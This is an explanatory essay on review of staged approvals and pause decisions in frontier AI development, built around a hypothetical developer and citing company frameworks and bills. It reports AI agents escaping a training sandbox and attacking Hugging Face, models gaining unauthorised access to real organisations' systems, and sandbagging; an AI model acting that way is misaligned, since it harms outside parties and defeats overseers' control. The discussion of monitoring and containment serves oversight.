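# Review of staged approvals and pause decisions in AI development

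## The decisions, the people who take them and the kinds of review

Under staged approval, a hazardous project proceeds in steps, and a named person or body must agree before each step begins. Drug trials and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades. Companies that develop frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached, have adopted versions of it. A pause order, by contrast, is a binding instruction to stop training, using or supplying a model, given by someone with the authority to do so.

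Some of these decisions became public in 2026. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before done so in response to safety concerns. Whether such a decision was sound, and who had the right to take it, depends first on which decision it was.

### One model from plan to product

Marlow, a hypothetical company of 300 people, plans to build a model named Heron. The company must first decide whether to start pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining can occupy a computing cluster for months. Nobody can test Heron before it is trained, so whoever approves the run has to rely on forecasts of its capabilities and on what Marlow can show about its own security.

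Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took such a decision in November 2026. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, it moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It wanted first to improve the protection of its model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and raise its standards of alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different decisions, because a company can delay training its next model without holding back the models it has finished, and vice versa.

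Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. Heron attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Marlow has to decide whether to start each RL run and then, repeatedly, whether to let it continue. Because Heron takes actions during RL, often with software tools, it can do damage before anyone outside Marlow has heard of the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier RL runs and internal use as the work the company had considered riskiest, because both can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

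The next decision is whether to use the model internally. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, says that once OpenAI's employees have a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. At Marlow, the engineers soon ask Heron to write training code for Heron 2. This is a separate decision, but it is easy to miss because there is no launch. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, that models used heavily inside AI developers may have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

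Marlow then lets forty selected security firms try Heron, and two months later opens it to anyone with an account. It could go further and publish the weights, but then it could not withdraw access as it can by closing an account, because it cannot recall copies that other people have made.

The series of decisions continues after release. Marlow may train Heron a little more or give the same weights a new tool, and either change can make an earlier approval out of date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers such changes if they could plausibly take a model past a danger threshold that the existing safeguards report does not address. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing weights and adding significant features. It covers a small update only if the update causes an unexpectedly large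 rise in capability.

Last, Marlow may pause some of this work and later resume it. Resuming is listed as a separate decision because a pause seldom ends all at once. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its suspended workloads one at a time to determine which could safely restart.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. These stages are coarser than Heron's history. Developers can start pretraining, enlarge an RL run or use a model to help build its successor without the model changing stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the company's RL guidelines of September 2026 cover only RL training,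 not internal or external deployment, so they do not fill all of these gaps.

### What counts as a review

In a review, someone other than the person who took or proposed a decision examines it. Marlow's chief executive rereading her own memo is therefore not a review. The term covers four distinct activities.

The most familiar kind of review takes place inside the company before the decision. People who did not build Heron read the test results and then advise on the decision or, in a stricter arrangement, must agree to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. Internal reviewers can work fast and see confidential material, but they work for the same company as the people whose work they examine.

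People whom the company does not employ carry out an outside check before the decision. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the hacking abilities of its Astra model before deploying it. Such testers supply evidence, but the company still makes the decision.

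The timing of an outside review matters as much as its independence. Anthropic promises outside review of its periodic risk reports in certain cases, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the company's board receiving it, so the board may finish before they do. Anthropic writes that it will try to have the reviewers finish first. Until then, the outside review checks the reasoning but need not delay anything.

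In an appeal, a party affected by a decision already taken asks another body to reconsider it. The party might be a customer who has lost access or a developer facing a government order. Company frameworks come close to offering appeals. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about a violation of its framework, and its board may reverse a decision, but the framework contains no procedure by which an employee, tester or customer can require the board to reconsider a decision.

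When judges review a public authority's decision, they usually ask whether the authority had the legal power to make it, followed the required procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. They seldom make the decision again themselves. A private company's decision to release a model reaches court by other routes, such as a claim for breach of contract or an enforcement action under a statute.

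That habit of the courts rests on a distinction that applies to all review, between whether a decision was right and whether somebody took it properly. Suppose Marlow's head of security approves Heron's release without opening the final test report, and the report turns out to contain nothing alarming. Her decision was right, but she took it badly. If she had read everything, consulted everyone and missed a flaw that no available test could find, her decision would have been wrong even though she took it properly.

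Anthropic has separate reviews of procedure and substance. About once a year it commissions an outside party to check whether it kept to its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so passing it shows that the company followed its rules but not that its models are safe. The outside reviewers of its risk reports comment on the strength of the reasoning and state where they disagree with the key claims.

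Some reviews cover both how a decision was made and whether it still appears reasonable in the light of new information. Anthropic commits to doing this in its risk reports for certain internal deployments that took place between reports. The second question involves hindsight, so a fair reviewer would record separately what the decision-makers knew at the time.

### Who decides today

OpenAI's central reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee drawn from across the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and submit a report on its capabilities. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive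 or their designate, who makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

The SAG has no veto. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board is the only body that can overrule the chief executive, and it can do so only after the chief executive has made a decision.

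This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it. OpenAI's November account keeps the same bodies but describes the process more loosely. OpenAI writes there that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which leaves open whether this happens at every stage.

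At OpenAI, on-call staff can halt work that only the leadership could have approved for release. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most safety-minded industries also require less authority to stop work than to approve it, for reasons given in the next part of this section.

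Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, must both approve each risk report and any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the report as well if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also singles out this condition. The extra check applies where companies are most tempted, since almost any company could make the marginal-risk argument about almost any model.

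Since April 2026, the Trust may also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The log also confirms that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But the policy requires the company to delay only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

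Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, relied on internal councils. If a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body had to find its safety case adequate before general release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.) Google may have changed this arrangement since.

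Governments have more say over the supply of models than over their training. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to both laws, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. In its policy newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation, which suggests that the act does not do so now.

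Much of the discussion about training has concerned notice rather than permission. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed that before a large training run, developers tell the public or their home governments its dates, computing power, expected capabilities, security measures and who will test the result. He observed that governments had until recently learned of powerful new models from company blog posts. Some of the American reporting duties he could point to rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked the month the paper was published. Even if developers shared everything on Belfield's list, a government could prepare for a training run but would gain no power to refuse it.

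### Why a wrong "go" and a wrong "stop" differ

Return to Marlow on the day before it opens Heron to the public. A reviewer asks for thirty more days of testing. Delay costs $2 million a day in idle machines and lost sales, so the request costs $60 million. Marlow's analysts put the chance that Heron helps someone cause a $10 billion disaster at 2 per cent, and think the extra tests would bring it down to 1 per cent. That reduction is worth $100 million on average, and Marlow should wait. In general, waiting pays when

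(p − q) × H > c × t

where p is the chance of harm if the company proceeds now, q the chance after the delay, H the size of the harm, c the daily cost of waiting and t the number of days.

The decision depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the tests would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the benefit falls to $50 million and Marlow should release. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If H is $200 billion, a reduction of 0.03 percentage points would cover the cost of the month, but no current test of a model can measure risk that precisely.

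The formula also ignores that people will notice and correct a needless delay more easily than a reckless release. A needless delay shows up in Marlow's accounts every day, and the company can end it at any time. A reckless release looks like a success until it causes harm, and if the harm is a stolen set of weights or an epidemic, no later decision can undo it. People also eventually learn that a release was bad, but a company that stops may never find out whether it needed to, so the people who ordered the stop will have trouble defending it.

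Stopping can still delay research, and it isn't always safe. OpenAI reports that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring alone adds about a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic makes the more serious objection that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. A lost lead may be as hard to recover as a leaked file. The argument is a strong one, but it depends on what rivals would really do, and it comes from a company that profits from going ahead.

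The imbalance is also much greater for some decisions than for others. Marlow can withdraw Heron from its own staff within the hour, but it can never withdraw published weights. When a decision to proceed is hard to reverse, the review has to come first, because a later review could change little. An emergency stop can take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, provided the review happens within days, since each day of a mistaken stop adds to the harm.

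## Deciding which decisions need review and how much

A company that trains a frontier model makes thousands of decisions a month and cannot send them all to a committee. It needs a sorting method that is quick enough for daily use and hard to get around when a launch date is near. The procedure below uses five questions to assign each decision to one of four levels of review. No company or regulator uses it in exactly this form, and a reasonable reviewer could draw some of the lines between levels differently.

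### Five questions and four levels

The first question is whether the company can undo the decision, which means restoring the earlier situation, for outsiders as well as itself, before the worst outcome occurs. Marlow can close a customer's account, but it cannot undo an attack that the customer has already carried out with Heron. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, argues that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

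The next question is how bad the worst outcome would be and who would bear it. Three classes are enough: losses to the company alone, limited harm to outsiders, and severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it. The worst outcome here is the worst one that a competent critic could defend with a plausible chain of events. Without that limit, people could imagine a catastrophe resulting from any decision, and every decision would fall into the severe class.

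The two answers together give a starting level.

| | Loss falls on the company | Limited harm to outsiders | Severe harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can undo it | Record only | Internal second look | Outside check |
| Company cannot undo it | Internal second look | Outside check | Outside consent |

At the lowest level of review, the person deciding writes down the decision and the reason, then goes ahead. An internal second look means a colleague who does not report to that person must agree first. In an outside check, people the company does not employ examine the evidence before the company acts. The company may proceed over their objections, but it must answer them in writing. Outside consent means the company may not begin until a body it does not control approves.

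The remaining questions adjust this result. If the person deciding stands to gain from going ahead, such as by earning a bonus, meeting a launch date or escaping blame, the decision moves up one level. A personal stake can raise it no higher than an outside check, because outside checkers do not share that stake. If the decision repeats a case that reviewers have already examined, it moves down one level. OpenAI similarly holds that models it distils or fine-tunes from a parent model below its High danger threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. A second RL run counts as a repeat if it has the same tools, scale and safeguards as the first, but not if it adds internet access.

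The time available determines whether the review comes before or after the action. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop the agents and consult colleagues, but a two-week outside review would have ended long after the damage. Urgency therefore justifies an emergency stop before review, but it rarely justifies going ahead before review. If a hospital under attack asks for a model that can find the flaw in its systems, refusing may also lead to deaths, and the company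 should get the best review it can in the hours available.

### Twelve decisions sorted

The table applies the procedure to a developer like Marlow. "Dangerous model" means one whose capabilities could contribute to severe harm.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Worst outcome | Adjustment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a small experiment on an isolated machine | Yes | Company loses computing time | None | Record only |
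| Stop a run in an emergency | Yes | Company's machines stand idle | No time to wait | Record only, then a second look within days |
| Repeat an RL run with the same tools and scale | Yes, while containment holds | Severe | Repeats a reviewed case | Internal second look |
| Leave agents running under a standing instruction | Yes | Limited harm to outsiders | None | Internal second look at fixed intervals |
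| Class an incident as minor | Yes, while the logs survive | Company's own systems suffer | Team gains | Internal second look; outside check if the activity reached outsiders |
| Start pretraining a larger model | Yes, while the weights are secure | Severe | None | Outside check |
| Begin using a dangerous model internally | Yes, within hours | Severe | None | Outside check |
| Give a dangerous model to selected firms | Mostly, by closing accounts | Severe | None | Outside check |
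| Overrule a written warning of severe harm | Yes, until the harm begins | Severe | None | Outside check |
| Open a dangerous model to everyone | No, for uses already made | Severe | None | Outside consent |
| Publish a dangerous model's weights | No | Severe | None | Outside consent |
| Weaken a rule against severe harm | Not what the company does under it | Severe | None | Outside consent |

Some of these placements depend on facts about the company. An outside check is enough for pretraining if Marlow can stop the run and delete the result. If a capable thief could copy the weights first, Marlow couldn't undo the decision, and pretraining would need as much review as publishing the weights. Protecting weights was also one of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its own pretraining.

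Few institutions in the United States support the top level of review. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Until some outside body can refuse consent, a company that takes the procedure seriously can at least commission an outside check, publish the result and wait a fixed period before acting.

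### Decisions that are easy to miss

Nobody at Marlow will overlook the need to review Heron's release. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and earlier ones may have made it all but inevitable. Their examples include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

When an engineer classes an incident as minor, usually nobody else will look at it. Some of OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their judgement in May may have been reasonable given what they knew. But a second person with no stake in the run might have asked what else could produce such traffic, which would have taken an hour.

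The cause that a company assigns to an incident matters as much as the incident's grade. If a faulty setting is to blame, the company corrects the setting, but if the model's aims are to blame, it may have to retrain the model. The choice of explanation therefore deserves its own review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The letter attributed them to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and according to the list, Anthropic later walked it back.

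Ignoring a warning leaves even less trace, because people rarely write down a decision to do nothing. Marlow could give every written warning an owner and a deadline of, say, five working days. If the owner didn't answer by then, Marlow would treat that as the owner's decision to overrule the warning, and sort it like any other decision.

A standing instruction is a decision that stays in effect even after everyone has forgotten it. Suppose that in March an engineer tells a group of Heron agents to keep the company's software tests passing, and in June she changes teams. In August the agents receive a stronger version of Heron and permission to alter live systems. Her instruction now authorises far more than she approved, although nobody decided to extend it. An expiry date and a named owner would prevent this, provided the instruction also lapses when the model or its tools change.

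### Weakening the safety rules themselves

A company that finds a safety rule inconvenient can break it or rewrite it. Breaking the rule triggers any process the company has for violations, but a rewrite may look like routine maintenance even though it affects every later decision under the rule. The people who propose the rewrite often have a model that the old version would hold back.

Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind in February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Version 2.2 committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment, which is another item on Calvin's list, and left the narrower duty to delay described earlier.

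Anthropic replaced the old commitment with separate statements of what it plans to do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. It also added a roadmap of safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, and internal veto points for large advances in capability. Mowshowitz's critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change the contents at any time. He also complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

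His most interesting argument concerns the two lists. Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep things safe, so he reasons that anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough. Anthropic answers that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That could justify falling short of the recommended standard, but Anthropic is also conceding that it may proceed at a level of risk it would not accept for the industry as a whole. Outsiders bear most of that risk, which is a strong reason for someone outside Anthropic to review such a change before it takes effect.

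OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out in advance an exception for cases where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

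Because the conditions were public beforehand, outsiders can check any later adjustment against them. Their weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether all three are met. The first is also easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one adds less to the total risk. The third keeps OpenAI's standards above those of the rival it cites, but every other developer with the same clause could cite that rival too. The least careful company would then set the minimum standard for all of them. The clause may not survive OpenAI's revision of the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

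A review of a rule change can be short. The reviewer needs the old and new wording side by side, the reason for the change, and a list of the models and runs that the old wording would have stopped. If the list has any entries, the company should judge those models under the old rule and apply the new one starting with the next model. The same treatment suits voluntary measures. Amodei describes Anthropic's current ones as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could end one without formally breaking any rule, but it would lose just as much protection.

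### Which decisions current proposals select

Most proposals for outside review start with the release of a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would have developers test their models, publish the findings and engage an independent evaluator. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The policy covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. In an accompanying essay of the same title, Amodei compares the scheme to aircraft certification. He also grants that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, which is a reason to require their consent for only a few decisions.

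By November, Anthropic's chief executive wanted more than that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation built on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out their content:

1. Frontier companies would assess risk whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
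2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
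5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The first two principles cover the decisions to start training and to start internal use, which the June policy left to the company. Both are at the outside-check level in the table above. The proposal falls well short of what some legislators want. Representative Greg Casar responded that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

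A bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies building advanced AI would also need a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The charter requirement makes this the broadest of the bills, because the government would review whether a company may do the work at all.

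Other bills focus on emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that licensed outside organisations would also assess how companies respond to the risks they detect, which is close to reviewing ignored warnings. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems but would not specify when to use it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

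Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to CNA, citing Politico, the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The commerce department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

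Both texts rely on the word "imminent" to select decisions, which is questionable because it picks out cases where little time remains. A company that publishes weights creates a permanent risk that may take a year to do any harm. Before publication, the only time when refusal would work, a regulator with only an emergency power could find that the danger is not imminent enough to act.

Incident reporting has a related gap. Under Anthropic's June policy, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The deadline applies only once someone at the company classifies the incident as serious.

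### How a model comes to be covered

All these schemes need a test for which models they apply to. The usual one counts the arithmetic operations performed in training. For the most common kind of language model, a rough estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. If Heron has 200 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25.

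That would put Heron above one proposed compute threshold and below another. Anthropic's proposed rule would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets the threshold at 10^26 and would require government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If Marlow earns $300 million a year and spends $700 million on research, neither would apply, because Marlow is below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds and Heron is below the bill's compute threshold.

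The operation count is useful because a developer knows it roughly before training begins, so a law can require a review of the decision to start. But it measures computing effort, which is becoming a weaker guide to danger. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and therefore proposes to review the criteria at least yearly and eventually replace the operation count with a measure of capability. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the operations. Better tools, or more computing time for each answer, can make a finished model more dangerous without adding to its training total. The count also wrongly catches very large models that do nothing hazardous.

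A capability test looks at what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. It can identify a small but dangerous model if someone tests that model. At the start of pretraining there is no model to test yet, so the capability test has to rely on forecasts. It also misses abilities that testers fail to elicit. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under test than in real use, as a risk under study.

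The tests do not cover some dangers. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it is measurable. If a harm is plausible and severe but has no good test, OpenAI can at most add it to a list of research topics. The developer also usually runs the tests itself, so it helps decide whether the rules apply to it.

The two tests work better together. An agency can use a count of operations to decide which developers must test their models, and use the results to decide what those developers must do next. A small company with a well-distilled model would still escape the testing requirement unless the agency could also designate individual models based on evidence of danger.

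Someone must also be able to change the definition of which systems need review. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This guards against quiet weakening but also makes the definition slow to catch up with new techniques. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would let the secretary of the new department define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that can change as the technology does. A secretary could tighten or relax that threshold in a week. A law could instead let the agency extend coverage at once but require outside consent before reducing it.

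### What a delay has to buy

An outside check takes time, and the cost can be large. Take a developer for which each day of delay costs $20 million, ten times Marlow's figure. A review lasts 14 days. Suppose that 1 per cent of the decisions of this kind are dangerous, and that review catches half of the dangerous ones in time. The earlier inequality for waiting still applies, with the reduction in risk split into two parts. Review pays when

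d × s × L > c × t

where d is the share of decisions that are dangerous, s the share of those that review catches and L the loss avoided when it catches one, while c and t keep their earlier meanings. The delay costs 14 × $20 million, or $280 million. Review prevents a loss in 0.5 per cent of cases. So L has to exceed $280 million ÷ 0.005, which is $56 billion.

The answer is very different for a reversible step. If the company can cap the loss at $1 billion by switching the system off, review is worth 0.5 per cent of that on average, or $5 million. At $20 million a day, that justifies six hours of delay, which is enough time for a proper internal second look but hardly enough for an outside check.

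The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| None | $56bn |
| Delay costs $2m a day | $5.6bn |
| Review takes 3 days | $12bn |
| Review takes 42 days | $168bn |
| 5% of decisions are dangerous | $11.2bn |
| 0.1% of decisions are dangerous | $560bn |
| Review catches 90% of dangerous decisions | $31bn |
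| Review catches 10% of dangerous decisions | $280bn |

The share of decisions that are dangerous matters greatly and is the least well-known number. Two honest analysts could differ on it by a factor of fifty. The length of the review is easier to control. If ten of the fourteen days overlap with work the company would do anyway, the review adds only four days of delay and the threshold drops to $16 billion.

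The durations in the table are realistic. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. It is also postponing its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. At the illustrative $20 million a day, a six-week delay would cost $840 million.

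The calculation also helps assess the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which would apply after evaluators had found an imminent risk. On these assumptions, $1 billion would be far too low a threshold for reviewing every release for two weeks. But if half of the models that evaluators flag are truly dangerous, the threshold for a 14-day halt falls to about $1.1 billion.

The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly who pays. The company bears the $280 million, while outsiders bear most of the $56 billion. A company that expected to pay only a tenth of the damage would refuse review unless the loss reached $560 billion. Legal liability narrows that gap. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,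 agrees, and adds that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

Reviewers also wrongly hold up some safe decisions. If they delay 5 per cent of them for a further 30 days, the average cost rises by about $30 million and the threshold rises to $62 billion. But people prepare more carefully when they know that a stranger will read their work, so review may keep some dangerous proposals from being submitted. The formula also assigns a dollar value to deaths, leaves out what users lose while they wait, and assumes that rivals do not change their plans. It is most useful for comparing one kind of decision with another, and it should not be the only basis for deciding a close case.

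### The objection that review becomes routine

People who have worked under heavy approval systems often object that reviewing everything is no better than reviewing nothing. A reviewer with 100 files and a 40-hour week has 24 minutes for each. If 99 are harmless, she learns to expect harmless files, so she spends the same 24 minutes on the dangerous one and approves it too. Engineers learn to write whatever gets a file approved. Because everyone can then point to an approval, the company may be less careful than if nobody had signed off.

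The objection is sound against uniform review, and it is the main argument for having levels. In the earlier example, an average of one decision in 100 is dangerous. If the five questions put 80 per cent of the danger into the top ten decisions, the dangerous share of that group is 8 per cent, and a 14-day review is worth its cost once the avoidable loss exceeds $7 billion. For the other ninety the threshold is $252 billion, so the company should leave them at the lower levels. The same reviewer now has four hours for each file in the top group.

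But teams will learn the sorting questions, and some will describe a new RL run as a repeat or split one large change into six small ones. The usual remedy is random sampling. Suppose Marlow makes 1,000 record-only decisions a month, and ten of them belong at a higher level. An independent reader who examines a random 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten in a month, and a more than 99 per cent chance over a year. Sampling at this rate is enough to expose a team that habitually misclassifies its work.

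Sampling is much worse at finding rare events. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each case lay in a single transcript, a 5 per cent sample would have had less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. For dangers that rare, a company needs software that searches every record and passes the few suspicious ones to a person with time to read them.

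## Approving a training run before it starts and while it continues

Marlow's next model, Heron 2, will have 400 billion parameters and train on 25 trillion tokens of text. By the estimate given earlier, pretraining will take about 6 × 10^25 operations, five times as many as Heron took. A run of that size needs an outside check before it starts, so Marlow has to set out its reasons in a form that outsiders can examine.

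The procedure has eight steps. Marlow describes the run, forecasts what it will produce, shows that it is secure and contained, and files a safety case. Someone then tries to find flaws in the case, and the people with authority decide whether to approve the run. If they approve it, they set checkpoints and decide in advance what will halt it. Many of these steps appear in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for RL runs published on 28 September 2026. Most of them also suit pretraining.

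### The application

An approval covers only the run that the application describes, so the description has to be exact enough for someone to notice a departure from it. Marlow would give the purpose of the run, the planned number of operations, the sources of the data, the dates, the location of the machines, the tools and networks the model can reach, and the name of the person in charge. The entry under "tools" is "none" for pretraining but may be the longest in the file for an RL run. If an engineer adds a web browser in the third week, the approval no longer covers the run.

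The forecast should be specific enough to turn out wrong, because a reviewer cannot use a claim like "Heron 2 will be much better at finding software flaws". Marlow could instead write that Heron completes 30 per cent of a set of day-long security tasks, that it expects Heron 2 to complete 45 to 60 per cent, and that it sees a one-in-ten chance of more than 70 per cent. Marlow should then protect the run as if Heron 2 will exceed 70 per cent, because it cannot rebuild its data centre halfway through.

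Security keeps people from stealing the weights, while containment keeps the model from acting outside the limits the company has set. A model in pretraining only predicts text, so theft is the main concern. In RL the model acts, so containment matters at least as much. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has run its models in sandboxes that limit their privileges, inside virtual machines isolated from the host computer, on clusters with no internet connection. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines extend such attacks to every service a model could access during training, including a stored copy of web pages.

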